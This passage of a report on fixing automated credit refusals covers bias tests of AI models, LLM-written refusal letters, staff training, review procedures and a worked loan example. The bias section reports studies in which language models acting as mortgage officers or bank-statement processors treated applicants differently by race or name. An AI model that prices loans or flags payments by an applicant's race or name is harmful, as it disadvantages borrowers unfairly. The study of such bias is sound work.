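Tests for racial bias in AI models' decisions have given different results. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes tests in which models acted as mortgage officers and were given the applicant's race. In one test with little financial information, interest rates differed by race in 51% of cases, though fuller information generally reduced the differences. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the person's name, across 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Groups ranked in a consistent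 order only in hiring, where the effect was small and names suggesting white men scored lowest.

Some reports of bias may be noise. Morla and colleagues show that even if a model treats everyone alike, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups will average about 2.25 times the gap between two repeated runs. An auditor who compares those two gaps directly will mistake this difference for bias.

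Bias can also enter before anyone decides on the loan. *MortarBench* (2026) tests models that process mortgage applications. Seven models had to identify foreign transfers in bank statements where only the sender's name varied. They classified 15.7% of transfers from people with English names as foreign, and a far higher share when the names came from other languages. For company names, the difference averaged 64.9 percentage points. An applicant who has to explain an ordinary payment from a relative may never learn that the name prompted the question.

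Language models are cheap enough to use for every letter, and the checks add little to the cost. The main objection is that false letters are as well written as true ones.

### Access and training for staff

A bank could let employees see the data behind a refusal, such as the income and card balance the system used and where each figure came from. The FCA experiment gives some reason to think this would help. More than 90% of participants noticed the false debt collection account when they had the applicant's true details, and an employee with a payslip and a bank statement is in a similar position. But the participants had only a few entries to compare and earned money for getting it right, so a busy employee with 40 fields on the screen would miss more.

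Showing staff the rules as well would make it easier for them to alter entries, as some consultants at Main Finance did. Staff might also feel more confident but notice fewer flaws, as participants who saw the algorithm's rule did compared with those who had the full list. Training should therefore include refusals that followed the rules but were still wrong.

Live contact with the people who run the model would help employees when they do not understand the stated reason. The consultant who read "unstable financial situation" on the screen could have asked an analyst, while the customer was still there, which entry had triggered it. Main Finance's consultants could already chat with the supplier, which helped them use the software, but they still did not know its rules. The main expense is the analysts' time. The bank could use recurring questions to identify which wordings it should replace.

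Banks also need to hear from refused customers, since those who leave confused rarely come back to complain. A bank could ring 100 of them a week later, ask what reason the employee gave, and compare their answers with the reasons on file. If 30 customers named a reason the system had never produced, managers would know that staff were making up explanations or that customers had misunderstood them. Seed sorters gave better explanations after the supply chain managers who relied on them complained, but they could also see how the seeds grew.

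The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because it comes from members of the public and from other kinds of work. The main objection is that even if access and training succeed, an employee who finds an error but has no authority over the decision can only tell the customer that the bank has made a mistake.

### A power to reopen the case

Somebody at the bank needs the authority to change a refusal. EU borrowers can now ask for a review in most consumer lending. How well a review works depends on who can ask for it and on what grounds, what the bank records, and how the bank keeps its answers consistent.

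Both customers and branch staff should be able to ask for a review of a refusal, because a bank that waits for customers to object will miss many mistakes. In the FCA experiment, about half of the participants accepted the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income, even when given the most helpful explanation and warned about errors. A small group of reviewers whose pay does not depend on how many loans they approve could decide these reviews.

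The grounds need to be clear to customers. The messages in the FCA experiment, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), told applicants that the lender could reconsider only if they gave a "valid, appropriate reason". They did not explain what would count as one. A form could offer three grounds, each of which leads to a different response:

| Ground | Example | What the bank does |
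|---|---|---|
| An entry is wrong | Income of 310 instead of 3,100 | Corrects the entry and runs the application again |
| The system lacks a relevant fact | Severance pay that covers the months before a pension | A reviewer checks the evidence and decides |
| The rule itself seems wrong | Refusal of everyone who arrived in the last six months | The people responsible for the model review the rule |

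Correcting a wrong entry takes very little judgement, so it carries less risk of favouritism than considering missing facts. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of a self-employed worker whose income is uneven but who keeps a cash reserve and meets every commitment. A traditional model may favour applicants with a fixed salary, but a reviewer could look at a year of the worker's bank statements. A reviewer should not deal with a bad rule by making exceptions, because people who never asked for a review would still be refused.

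For each case, the bank should record the original data and score, the new fact and the evidence for it, the reviewer's name and reasons, and whether the borrower later repaid. With these records, the bank can tell whether a reviewer made an exception openly or altered the data, and it can find similar cases. For example, if one card company has been sending outdated balances to the credit bureau, the bank can recheck other recent refusals that relied on that company's data.

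Reviewers may still treat similar customers differently. The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had three systems decide what remedy customers should get for financial complaints. Two of them, both language models, first rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep the facts the same, and each judged its own versions. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Styles associated with older, college-educated or better-off people got slightly more generous answers, but no gap was larger than half a percentage point.

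Rewriting every complaint in the same plain style reduced the gaps linked to education and social status by about 90% in one system, but reversed two of the gaps in another. It did not make decisions on individual complaints more stable in either system. This suggests a standard form might make reviews fairer between groups but would not remove chance differences. Human reviewers may vary more or less than these models.

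A bank can measure how often its reviewers disagree by sending some cases to two reviewers who cannot see each other's answers. If they disagreed on 30 of 200 randomly chosen cases, the rate would be 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. The bank could discuss those 30 cases with all its reviewers and write down how to handle similar ones.

The reviews may cost the bank more than they earn. Suppose each review costs 40 and reviewers approve 20 of every 100 cases. With the earlier figures of 600 earned on a good loan and 4,000 lost on a bad one, the bank gains 3,400 overall if one of the 20 borrowers defaults but loses 1,200 if two do. Correcting a wrong entry is much cheaper because it takes a few minutes and the bank still uses the scorecard to decide.

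The main objection to reopening cases is that it brings back the discretion that the bank automated lending to remove. It also favours people who have the time and confidence to ask. Letting staff start a review, and rechecking similar refusals, would reduce that advantage, but a customer who applies online and doesn't ask for a review could still miss out on one.

### Back to the applicant with 235 points

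The applicant fell 15 points short, mainly because the system recorded card use at 85% of the limits. How much each remedy helps depends on why that figure is so high. The credit bureau may have an old balance, and true card use may be 40%. The figure may be right but result from a single emergency, such as a roof repair. Or it may be right and reflect the applicant's usual card use.

| Remedy | The balance is wrong | The balance comes from one emergency | The balance is right and nothing is unusual |
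|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Staff can see that card use cost the most points, but not that the balance is wrong | The scorecard has no row for emergencies | Staff can explain the refusal accurately |
| Language model | A letter that includes the 85% gives the applicant a chance to notice the error | A chatbot can record the story but not change the score | The letter can explain that 40% would have been enough |
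| Access and training | An employee can compare the balance with a card statement | The employee can understand the problem but not act on it | The employee can ask an analyst to check the advice |
| Power to reopen | Staff correct the balance, the score rises to 255 and the system approves the loan | A reviewer can approve the loan, but another might not | The reviewer upholds the refusal |

The applicant with the wrong balance needs more than a reviewer, who can correct the figure only if somebody notices the error. A notice that gives the reason as "use of existing credit limits" makes the error much harder to spot than one that gives the figure "85%". If the bank includes the figure and its source in the letter, the applicant can check it against a card statement right away.

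A readable scorecard would do little for the applicant with the roof repair, because this one is already readable and still produced a refusal. The reviewer has to decide whether one large bill is a weaker sign of future repayment trouble than months of ordinary overspending. That seems likely, but the scorecard's records do not distinguish between the two. If the bank approves such cases and records the reason each time, it will eventually have enough repayment records to check whether its reviewers were right, and it could then add a question about emergencies to the standard form.
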